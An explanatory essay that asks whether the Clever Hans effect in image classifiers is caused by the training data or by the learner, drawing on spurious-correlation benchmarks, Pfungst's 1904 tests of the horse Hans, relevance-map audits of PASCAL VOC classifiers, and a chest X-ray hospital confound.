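# Is the Clever Hans effect caused by the data or by the model? The evidence from image classifiers and spurious correlations

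## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gives correct outputs based on features that are irrelevant to its task. For instance, an image classifier may distinguish seabirds from forest birds by whether there is water in the background. The effect is named after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended gestures by the people around it. Ordinary testing tends to miss the effect because the model's answers are correct. Errors appear on new images in which the irrelevant feature no longer coincides with the correct answer.

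Researchers disagree about where the effect comes from. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) gave different explanations for two kinds of learning. When a model learns from labelled examples, they wrote, the effect comes mainly from spurious correlations in the data, which are statistical links between an irrelevant feature and the right answer that may not hold elsewhere. In anomaly detection, where a model trains on normal examples and must then flag unusual ones, they attributed the effect to the structure of the model. Only the second claim rests on their own experiments. For the first, they cited *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), an earlier audit of classifiers by Lapuschkin and colleagues.

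Several groups have since traced the effect to the model even where the examples have labels. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, blamed the usual training procedure. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, called shortcut learning "a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures". *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) still takes the older view, attributing such failures in many cases to dataset bias. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) attributes them both to dataset bias and to networks' tendency to learn simple features. Part of the disagreement is about how networks learn, but a good part seems to come from people using "data", "model" and "cause" in different senses.

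### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, people supply many examples, each with a label that gives the right answer. For a bird classifier, an example is a photograph and its label is "waterbird" or "landbird". The classifier is usually a neural network, which is a long formula that turns a photograph's pixel values into a score for each label. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture is its layout, which consists of its layers, the connections between them, and the activation functions that let it compute more than weighted sums.

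Training starts from random parameters or from parameters learned in earlier training on other pictures, which is called pretraining. The network computes an output for a photograph, and a loss function measures the mismatch between output and label as a number. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and network output f(x) equals log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). This is close to zero when the output is large and has the right sign, and it grows as the output moves the wrong way. An optimiser, typically some form of stochastic gradient descent, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, and repeats this step many thousands of times.

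Standard training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) aims for the lowest average loss over the training set. Practitioners often add regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, to keep the network from fitting the training photographs too closely. Nothing in the procedure specifies which part of a photograph should determine the network's answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that the network gets images and labels, but no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird.

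To check the result, researchers randomly set aside some of the available examples before training as a test set. The random split makes the training and test sets statistically alike. This similarity lets researchers use the test set to check for mere memorising, but any link between background and label in the training set will also appear in the test set, so the check fails to expose the Clever Hans effect.

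### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the later evidence uses two benchmarks from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs from a collection sorted by species and pasted them onto new scenes. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

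Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water. On a test set built in the same proportions, it is right for 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds, so it scores 95%. A classifier that depends only on the bird, and gets one in twenty wrong whatever the background, also scores 95%, so nobody could tell from the score which rule produced it.

Sorting the test pictures into four groups by label and background shows the difference. The background rule gets every waterbird on water and every landbird on land right, and every other picture wrong. The bird rule is 95% accurate in all four groups. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst, is therefore 0% for the background rule and 95% for the bird rule.

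Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the standard way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. A pure background rule could have produced neither figure, so the network must have used the bird to some extent. It also classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. In their actual test set, Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure, and then reweighted the average to match the training proportions. A group with 56 training examples is hard to learn from in any case, so low worst-group accuracy is a sign of reliance on the background but does not measure it exactly.

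The second benchmark uses CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, which is correlated with gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Standard training gave an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group, which is below chance. The correlation was already in the portraits as collected.

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations by where they arise. Some exist in the world, as waterbirds are found on water more often than landbirds are. Others come from the sampling, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others. Either kind can mislead a model. The distinction matters for remedies because more careful collecting can remove the signature, but a representative sample will still show most waterbirds on water.

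### Informative and redundant shortcuts

Steinmann and colleagues also offer a definition that fits most of this work. A task has a set of relevant features, which solve it in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, however strong. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on spurious features instead of relevant ones, and they treat Clever Hans behaviour as the same thing.

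Which features count as relevant, or core, depends on what people want the model to do. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reversed the usual Waterbirds task by training networks to name the background instead of the bird. The networks could do this well when no bird was in the picture but did poorly when bird and background conflicted, so here the bird was the shortcut. With the same pictures, either feature can therefore be the shortcut that produces the Clever Hans effect, depending on which one the network is trained to name.

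No single definition is widely accepted, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a unified formal one. The most important difference for the dispute about causes is whether the shortcut contains information about the label that the core feature lacks. The standard of comparison is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input and so has the lowest possible error on the training distribution. In what follows, y is the label, s is the core feature and z is the shortcut.

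A shortcut is informative if p(y | s, z) differs from p(y | s), meaning that the shortcut improves prediction of the label even when the core feature is known. For example, if the Waterbirds images were heavily blurred, the bird alone might give the right label only 90% of the time, while the background still gave it 95% of the time. If both kinds of bird are equally common and errors about the bird do not depend on the background, then when bird and background point to different labels, the odds are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about two to one, in favour of the background. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore follows the background in every conflict. Its answers are identical to those of a rule that ignores the bird, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. On such data, the better a learner meets the standard training objective, the more fully it will show the Clever Hans effect.

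A shortcut is redundant if p(y | s, z) = p(y | s), as happens when the core feature determines the label. If the bird always indicates the right label, the background adds no information and the Bayes-optimal classifier ignores it. The change between the two situations is fairly abrupt. If the bird indicates the right label 99% of the time, the odds are already about five to one in favour of the bird when it conflicts with the background.

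Puli and colleagues place both benchmarks among the redundant cases, since the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and hair colour determines it in CelebA. If they are right, the common explanation that shortcuts improve prediction during training cannot hold for these benchmarks, and something about the learner has to explain why networks rely on shortcuts anyway. The argument is strong, but it assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that every picture shows the bird or the hair clearly enough to determine the label. It also concerns the whole distribution, while a learner has only a sample. In Waterbirds that sample contains some 1,100 waterbirds, from which the network has to learn what gulls, pelicans and mallards have in common.

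The definition of a spurious feature can prejudge the question. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it as one that carries information about the target beyond the core feature during training and carries none in deployment. Under that definition, the background in Waterbirds, as Puli and colleagues describe it, would not count as spurious. At the other extreme, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies data in which the core feature determines every label, making the shortcut redundant. People tend to blame the data if they start from informative shortcuts and the learner if they start from redundant ones.

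Hermann and colleagues offer a way to treat both on one scale. They measure how far a model's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the core feature, do the same for the Bayes-optimal classifier, and subtract:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A model's excess reliance on a feature is its reliance beyond what the statistics of the data justify. One explanation of this excess separates a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a given learner can extract and use it. For example, a large background may be highly available even when the bird predicts the label better.

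### What "caused by" can mean

A small experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the difficulty with the word "cause". The researchers trained a network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training drawings, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new drawings that kept to these positions, but did no better than chance when position no longer matched shape. Both position and shape had predicted the label perfectly in training, so even a Bayes-optimal classifier could have used either. Three of the researchers add in *Shortcuts*, an article for general readers in The Gradient, that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

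One could remove the position shortcut by placing the stars and moons at random, so that position no longer predicts the shape, or by keeping the drawings and replacing the network. The network in the experiment was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. A convolutional network instead applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that this design would rule out the shortcut, but they did not test it.

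Both cures fit a simple scheme, in which "confounded" data are training data that contain a spurious correlation:

| | Learner that takes the shortcut | Learner that keeps to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Confounded data** | Clever Hans effect | No effect |
| **Data without the spurious correlation** | No effect | No effect |

Saying that the data caused the effect means that the effect goes away when the data change and the learner stays the same (the two cells of the left-hand column), while saying that the learner caused it means that the effect goes away when the learner changes and the data stay the same (the two cells of the top row). Both comparisons start from the same cell, and both statements can be true of the same model.

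For this reason, it makes little sense to ask how much of the effect is due to the data and how much to the model. If a shortcut lowers a model's worst-group accuracy by 40 points, and removing the correlation or changing the learner would each restore all 40, then the two contributions add up to 80 points for a loss of 40. We could split the credit evenly, but we would do the same for any two factors that are both necessary, so we would learn nothing about these two from the split.

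Researchers can measure how much the effect varies with the data and how much with the learner, but the answer depends on which collection of models they compare. If twenty different networks all train on Waterbirds, the data cannot explain any difference between them because it is the same for all of them, and the learner likewise cannot explain the differences when one network trains on twenty datasets.

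The evidence can settle something where real results depart from the table. If a learner showed the effect on data without any spurious correlation, the learner would be sufficient to cause it, which is roughly what Kauffmann and colleagues claim about anomaly detection. If every possible learner showed the effect on some confounded dataset, the data would be sufficient. Informative shortcuts come close to this second case, because a learner can avoid them only by making more errors on the training distribution, and it needs outside information about which feature is the core one. The learner is easier to blame when the shortcut is redundant, because a classifier could ignore it without making more errors.

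### What counts as the model

The meaning of "model structure" has also broadened. In the 2020 paper on anomaly detection, it referred to how each type of detector computes its score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extends the claim to other models that learn without labels. It attributes the effect to "inductive biases in the model and learning algorithm", a description that also covers the training objective.

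Researchers who blame the learner for supervised shortcuts also differ on which part of it is responsible. Hermann and colleagues point to the architecture, particularly nonlinear activation functions. Puli and colleagues point to the combination of cross-entropy and gradient descent. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points to discriminative training, in which a model learns to predict the label from the picture but not to model the picture itself. These claims can conflict. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model can learn to depend on a shortcut, whereas Hermann and colleagues find linear models relatively unbiased.

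Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues use the term most broadly in their 2020 paper, which lists four components that together determine it: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. Because training data is one of the four, a shortcut attributed to inductive bias may still be caused by the data. Elsewhere, the same paper describes inductive bias as the assumptions that a model incorporates, giving the choice of architecture as its example. That is closer to how Hermann and colleagues use the term when they contrast it with the statistics of the training data.

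From here on, "architecture" means only the layout of the network. "Learner" means everything except the training data that goes into producing a trained model: architecture, loss function, optimiser, regularisation and any pretraining. "Inductive bias" is the learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

Augmentation and pretraining don't fit neatly into this division. Augmentation means randomly cropping, recolouring or blurring pictures during training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) groups it with the data rather than the architecture, while Kauffmann and colleagues in 2024 counted the cropping built into some training methods as a bias of the algorithm. It is safest to refer to augmentation separately. Pretraining belongs to the learner here, but it brings in data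 of its own. The ResNet-50 in the Waterbirds experiment started from pretrained parameters. If those parameters already biased the network towards backgrounds, that bias counts as a property of the learner, even though it may have come from a spurious correlation in another set of pictures.

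## The horse: what was tested in Berlin and what it shows about cause

Hans was a Russian trotting horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin. By the summer of 1904 von Osten was showing him daily in a courtyard, free of charge. Visitors asked questions in German, and Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot, moving his head or walking up to an object. He seemed to read, tell the time, name musical notes and do fractions. When someone asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten.

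*Clever Hans* (1911; German original 1907), by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who conducted most of the tests, is the fullest record. In a supplement, Carl Stumpf, head of the psychological institute at the University of Berlin, recorded von Osten's account of how he had taught the horse. Von Osten stood a wooden pin in front of Hans, said "Raise the foot! One!" and guided the hoof by hand until it tapped once. He went on to two pins, then three, and later to a frame of sliding balls for multiplication. He rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots and used no whip. The training took four years, after three years with an earlier horse that had died. Tenants who had watched from the building told Stumpf that von Osten treated the horse like a child at school.

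In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including Stumpf and a circus manager, met to decide whether anyone was signaling to Hans on purpose. They reported that no tricks were involved. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, a question the commission had not tried to answer. The commission had also ruled out unintentional signals of the kinds that trainers used, reasoning that the circus manager would have noticed them. Stumpf later admitted that he had expected any hidden signal to be a faint sound, because he did not believe a horse could see movements that the circus manager had missed.

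Hans also answered correctly when von Osten was away. Schillings, a zoologist and traveller who had come as a sceptic, soon found that he could question the horse himself. This impressed people, but it was a weak test because Schillings, like von Osten, knew the answers and stood where Hans could see him. Changing the questioner therefore left the misleading link in place, as a randomly chosen test set does for a classifier.

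### Questioners who did not know the answer

Stumpf's investigation ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904, mostly in a canvas tent in the courtyard. Pfungst first compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. He alternated the two so that the horse's tiredness or bad mood could not explain a difference.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when he did not |
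|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. In some of the card trials, von Osten asked the questions. Hans tapped 14 when von Osten held up an 8 without seeing it, and tapped 8 when von Osten had seen it.

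Hans did slightly better with the calendar, naming the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out. The horse's keeper was standing by and turned out to know those four answers. From then on, Pfungst held that nobody present should know the answer.

### Blinders

These failures showed that Hans needed something from the people around him. To test whether he needed to see them, Pfungst fitted him with blinders and stood to one side, where the horse could hear him but had to turn to see him. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials the observers could not tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He answered 72% of those correctly. Anyone who counted these trials as blind would have concluded that Hans did not need to see, as several earlier observers apparently had.

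Wearing blinders 15 centimetres square, Hans answered 89% correctly in the 56 trials when he saw the questioner and 6% (two answers) in the 35 trials when he did not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. Sound seemed to matter little for the tapping, since Hans did as well when Pfungst only thought the question as when he spoke it.

### The movement of the head

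By then Pfungst had found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this, and Pfungst had been doing it himself for some time without noticing.

Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. If he stood upright, Hans did nothing, whatever the question. If he lowered his head, Hans began tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not there had been a question. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20, and when he asked for three plus four but stayed bent until 14, Hans tapped 14. He ran 26 such trials, with similar results. These trials used false signals to draw wrong answers from the horse, though some critics have complained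 that Pfungst never did this. They are the best evidence in the book that the movement controlled the tapping.

The colour tests support the same conclusion. Von Osten laid out a row of cloths and asked for one by colour, turning his head and body towards it as he asked. Hans walked in the direction von Osten was facing. Of the 63 wrong cloths Hans chose for von Osten, 73% were next to the correct one. His mistakes depended on where the cloths were and had no visible relation to their colours.

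The direct evidence about von Osten's head movements is weaker than the usual retelling suggests. To check whether the head jerk came before the horse stopped, one observer timed the questioner with a stopwatch while another timed the hoof. With Schillings as questioner, the jerk came first in 74% to 100% of trials, depending on the series. With von Osten, the figure ranged from 0% to 88% over six series, and in one series of eight trials the horse stopped first every time. Pfungst blamed the observers' lack of practice with such small movements. Their second series was better than their first, but von Osten declined to take part in a third.

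### Pfungst in the horse's place

Pfungst next tested whether other people made the same movement. In the laboratory he had 25 people, one at a time, stand beside him and concentrate on a number or a simple sum. He tapped with his hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. All but two gave a signal, and none worked out what he was looking for. One of the two had repeatedly tried to question Hans and had never got a response. People who began with the head bowed jerked it upward, and those who began with it tilted back usually moved it forward. Pfungst concluded that when mental tension ends, the head moves towards whatever position takes the least effort to hold.

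He also attached levers to the heads of four people and recorded their movements on smoked paper. The average jerk in forty recordings was 1 millimetre, with a range of 0.1 to 2.3. He judged that von Osten's jerks had been at most a fifth of a millimetre and Schillings's four or five times as large. The figure for von Osten is an estimate, because Pfungst had watched him but never measured him with the instrument. Von Osten's wide hat brim would have enlarged the movement by about half.

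Pfungst made the same mistakes as the horse. He often stopped one tap early or late, and when one person was thinking of 17, Pfungst stopped at 4, then at 9, then at 17. His reaction time, about 0.3 seconds, matched his estimate for Hans. These trials show that the movement carries enough information to produce right answers. But because Pfungst never heard the sums and had only the movement to go on, they don't show what a pupil who could count would have done in Hans's place.

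### Hans and the Elberfeld horses

Hans learned his answers in Berlin, and Stumpf and Pfungst tested him there, though people often call him a horse from Elberfeld, a town that is now part of Wuppertal. The University of Wuppertal's *The thinking horse from Elberfeld* repeats the mix-up in its title, but in it the ethicist Heike Baranzke traces the confusion to a story that begins in Berlin and only ends in Elberfeld. She calls von Osten an elementary school teacher, while Stumpf says he taught mathematics at a gymnasium, an academic secondary school.

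Karl Krall, a jeweller, connects Hans to Elberfeld. He met von Osten in 1905, worked with Hans and came to believe in the horse's intelligence. According to an older account reprinted in The Browser's *Daily Letter 145*, Krall bought two Arab stallions, Muhamed and Zarif, in 1908 and taught them by von Osten's method. The encyclopedia entry *Elberfeld Horses* says that Hans passed to Krall after von Osten died in 1909. Krall later added two more pupils, Hänschen and Berto. The Center for Inquiry (2013) lists them, with Muhamed and Zarif, as the Elberfeld horses.

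Krall's claims went well beyond von Osten's. In *Denkende Tiere* ("Thinking Animals", 1912), he described horses that extracted roots and understood German and French. One horse, Muhamed, supposedly found cube roots. A 1913 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, lists more than a dozen of his spellings of "Pferd", the German word for horse, including "fert", "bfrt" and "pfart". The writer took the variety as a sign that the horse was trying to spell the word by sound. One of the later horses was blind (accounts differ on which), and Krall's supporters argued that it could not have been following visual signals. This is a fair argument against head movements as the cue, but the horse could still have been responding to sound or touch.

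Some scientists were persuaded, including the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède. But *Thinking Horses* (Gisborne Times, 1915) reports that the director of a Paris institute of animal psychology thought the horses' abilities were greatly exaggerated. Critics also complained that Krall kept away investigators he did not like. In 1916 a professor at Würzburg published an open letter asking him to submit the horses to the tests that experimental psychologists wanted, and a critic writing afterwards knew of no reply.

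### Doubts about Pfungst's account

Claparède called Pfungst's experiments "very well conducted", but added "at least apparently", as quoted in La Bibliothèque Mondiale du Cheval's *Trained horses*. *Elberfeld Horses* goes further and says that Pfungst probably retrained the horse, knowingly or not, to fit his own theory.

Pfungst rewarded Hans over several weeks, and his success in getting the horse to tap 7 rose from 53% in the first half of his trials to 96% in the second. He credited his own growing skill, but the improvement could also have come from the horse learning his signals. He also noted that Hans came to ignore almost everyone else when Pfungst was near.

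Retraining does not explain the main result, though. Hans failed when von Osten asked questions without knowing the answers, while his accuracy when von Osten did know them stayed at about 90% throughout. Before the main investigation began, Schillings, with some help from Pfungst, had tried questions whose answers nobody present knew, and the results led him to give up his belief that the horse could reason. A more serious limitation is that von Osten withdrew Hans after learning the findings, so Pfungst could not repeat tests as he wanted.

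### The case for the data and the case for the horse

The case for blaming the data rests on Hans's lessons. Von Osten replaced the pins with balls and kept changing the numbers and words. Pfungst argued that there was "but one constant element", the final movement of the teacher's body. Hans got his carrot when he stopped at that movement. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movement shrank until onlookers could no longer see it. This account is a reconstruction, since nobody had studied the early lessons with the signal in mind, but it fits the later tests well. The laboratory trials also indicate that almost any teacher who knew the answer and watched the hoof would have given the same cue.

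Even so, following the questioner's movement was probably not the best way for Hans to earn a carrot. He was wrong about one time in ten with von Osten, and Pfungst traced nearly all such errors to the questioner moving too early or too late. A horse that could count would have done better by ignoring the questioner. In classifier terms, the shortcut was close to redundant, so something about the learner must explain why Hans relied on it.

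At the end of their paper on anomaly detectors, Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the horse would have remained a Clever Hans even if he had seen many sums with their correct answers, some of them with the trainer absent, because he was "structurally unable" to learn arithmetic. They present this as an analogy and give no evidence about horses. The Berlin tests show that Hans had not learned arithmetic, but they don't show that he was unable to, since he could earn his carrots without it. Pfungst also doubted that any method could have taught a horse to think, though he warned against generalising from one domesticated animal.

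If they are right about horses, their argument explains why Hans could not learn the task, but not why his lessons contained a cue that gave the right answers. If von Osten had always taught from behind a screen, a horse unable to count would have tapped more or less at random, as Hans did when nobody knew the answer, and there would have been no Clever Hans effect. The prediction is more plausible for the mixture that Kauffmann and colleagues describe, in which the trainer is absent only some of the time. But the remaining lessons still contain the cue, and following it in those lessons still gives the right answers.

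The horse's eyesight also matters, and their argument leaves it out. Pfungst concluded that Hans was far better than people at seeing small movements, perhaps because of the structure of the horse's retina. A learner with weaker eyesight might have noticed the larger movements in the early lessons but missed them as they became smaller. So both the horse's weakness at counting and his skill at watching people may have contributed to the effect, and that skill would have made the cue easy to use whether or not he could have learned to count.

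Nobody can separate these influences with one horse. Pfungst changed the conditions under which Hans answered after he had been trained, which identified the cue he was using. Finding out why Hans had come to depend on that cue would have meant changing the training. A second horse taught by a questioner it could never see would have tested the effect of the lessons, and a child taught with the same pins by the same man in full view would have tested the effect of the pupil. Krall's horses are the closest thing to a comparison, but they don't provide one because he taught the same kind of animal by the same method.

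## Audits of image classifiers trained with labels

Researchers audit a classifier roughly as Pfungst tested Hans. They look for a cue that the trained model may be using, then change it to see whether the answer changes. To help find the cue, they use attribution maps, which show how much each part of a photograph contributed to the model's output. They compute maps for many photographs and group similar ones, because similar maps may mean that the model reached its answers in the same way. If the maps in a group highlight a suspicious cue, researchers remove it from photographs that have it or paste it into photographs that don't.

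### Layer-wise relevance propagation and SpRAy

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method divides the model's score for a photograph among the pixels, so that the shares add up to the score:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for a label such as "horse", and R_p is the relevance of pixel p. Pixels with positive relevance counted towards the label, and those with negative relevance counted against it.

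LRP first runs the photograph through the network and records how much each unit contributed to each unit in the next layer. The contribution of unit i to unit j, written z_ij, is usually the output of unit i times the weight of the connection. LRP then assigns the whole score to the output unit and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions:

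R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 6 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer assigns relevance to the pixels. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, a relevance of 8 is split into 240 and −232. Practitioners therefore use variants, such as one that adds a small number to the denominator, although its shares no longer add up exactly.

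Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye with much care, so Lapuschkin and colleagues added Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them:

1. Compute the LRP map for every photograph of one class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same coarse grid, in this case 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. Write the links as a matrix W, put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W. If the maps fall into completely separate groups, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group.
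4. With real photographs the groups are loosely connected, so look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. The number before the jump suggests how many groups there are.

SpRAy can group similar maps, but a person then has to look at the photographs in each group and recognise whether the feature they share is part of a horse.

### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues audited a Fisher-vector classifier using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures with labels for twenty kinds of object. Classifiers of this type were among the best before deep networks replaced them. The classifier describes many small patches of a picture by their edges, compares these patches with 256 typical ones, and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers. It does this for the whole picture and again for seven parts, including each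 quarter. A linear classifier then computes a weighted sum of the numbers.

The classifier reached an average precision of 80.45% on horses, a measure of how well it ranked pictures with a horse above pictures without one. SpRAy sorted the classifier's relevance maps for horses into four groups. In one group, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it lay on a copyright tag near the bottom edge. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Apparently nobody had noticed the problem, although the benchmark had been widely used for years.

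When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. It labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow "horse" after they pasted the tag onto it. Across the test set, it recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in those without it.

Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag alone cannot account for a score of 80%. The hurdles probably account for some of the rest. On the other five animals in the benchmark (birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep), the same classifier scored only 42% to 60%. The gap suggests that the classifier was poor at recognising animals and did well on horses largely because of what surrounded them, although horses may simply be easier to recognise. If a classifier often misses the animal, the tag gives it information that it cannot get from the rest of the picture,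 even when a person can easily see the horse.

### A deep network on the same task

Lapuschkin and colleagues also audited a deep convolutional network. It scored 81.60% on horses, only slightly higher than the Fisher-vector classifier, but its maps centred on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output. For boats, the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the water and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while the network responded to the outline of the wreck.

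The two classifiers learned from different pictures, so the fact that only the Fisher-vector classifier took the shortcut doesn't show that the learner made the difference. That classifier learned from the 2007 photographs alone. The network began with parameters learned on ImageNet, a much larger collection whose 1,000 labels include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), and then trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. If the tag was rarer in the 2012 edition, the network had less opportunity to learn it.

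The same research group has given two explanations for the difference. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the comparison, attributed it largely to architecture, arguing that the Fisher-vector classifier used context to compensate for its lack of depth. In 2019 the group still attributed part of the difference to architecture, since treating each region of the picture separately makes it easy to put a large weight on one corner. But it also pointed to the small, uniform set of 2007 photographs and to what the network had already learned about animals from ImageNet. Both papers report the same scores, so the scores can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

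Training the network from random parameters on the 2007 photographs would have been a fairer test of architecture. Even then, small lettering might have been harder for the network to pick up, because it used crops 227 pixels wide while the Fisher-vector classifier used pictures up to 480 pixels wide.

The network had its own shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its maps by hand and found only with SpRAy. The network needed square pictures, so they had filled the space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Around an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produces smooth blue bands, and the network had learned to use smooth bands as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the space with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score sharply, while filling it with sky blue lowered the score much less. In pictures without an aeroplane, bands of a suitable plain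 colour raised the score.

The network does not seem to have depended mainly on the bands, as most of the relevance still fell on the aeroplane. But the finding counts against the idea that depth or pretraining protects a model from shortcuts in general, because the same network that ignored a tag in the horse pictures used the bands, which the researchers had added to its training data.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

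Medical images offer many such cues, because hospitals differ in both their equipment and how sick their patients are. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

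The model reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. Most of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai and most of the other X-rays from NIH, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The model's internal AUC of 0.931 is more misleading than its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, which people often cite as a failure at a new hospital. Pooling Mount Sinai and NIH inflated the internal score, because the model could gain from telling the two hospitals apart. Within Mount Sinai its AUC was 0.805, and within NIH it was 0.733. The Indiana score was higher than both, though it is a rough estimate based on only 39 pneumonia cases.

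Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but could also identify the hospital without them. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. This shows that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used it.

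To test whether a network would use the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers trained the same kind of network on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
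|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more accurately the hospital predicted the label, the better the models did at the training hospitals. When the label was equally common at those hospitals, the gap between their results and Indiana's nearly disappeared. The Indiana figures have a wide margin of error, about 0.09 either way, so the evidence that performance fell there is weaker than the evidence that it rose at the training hospitals.

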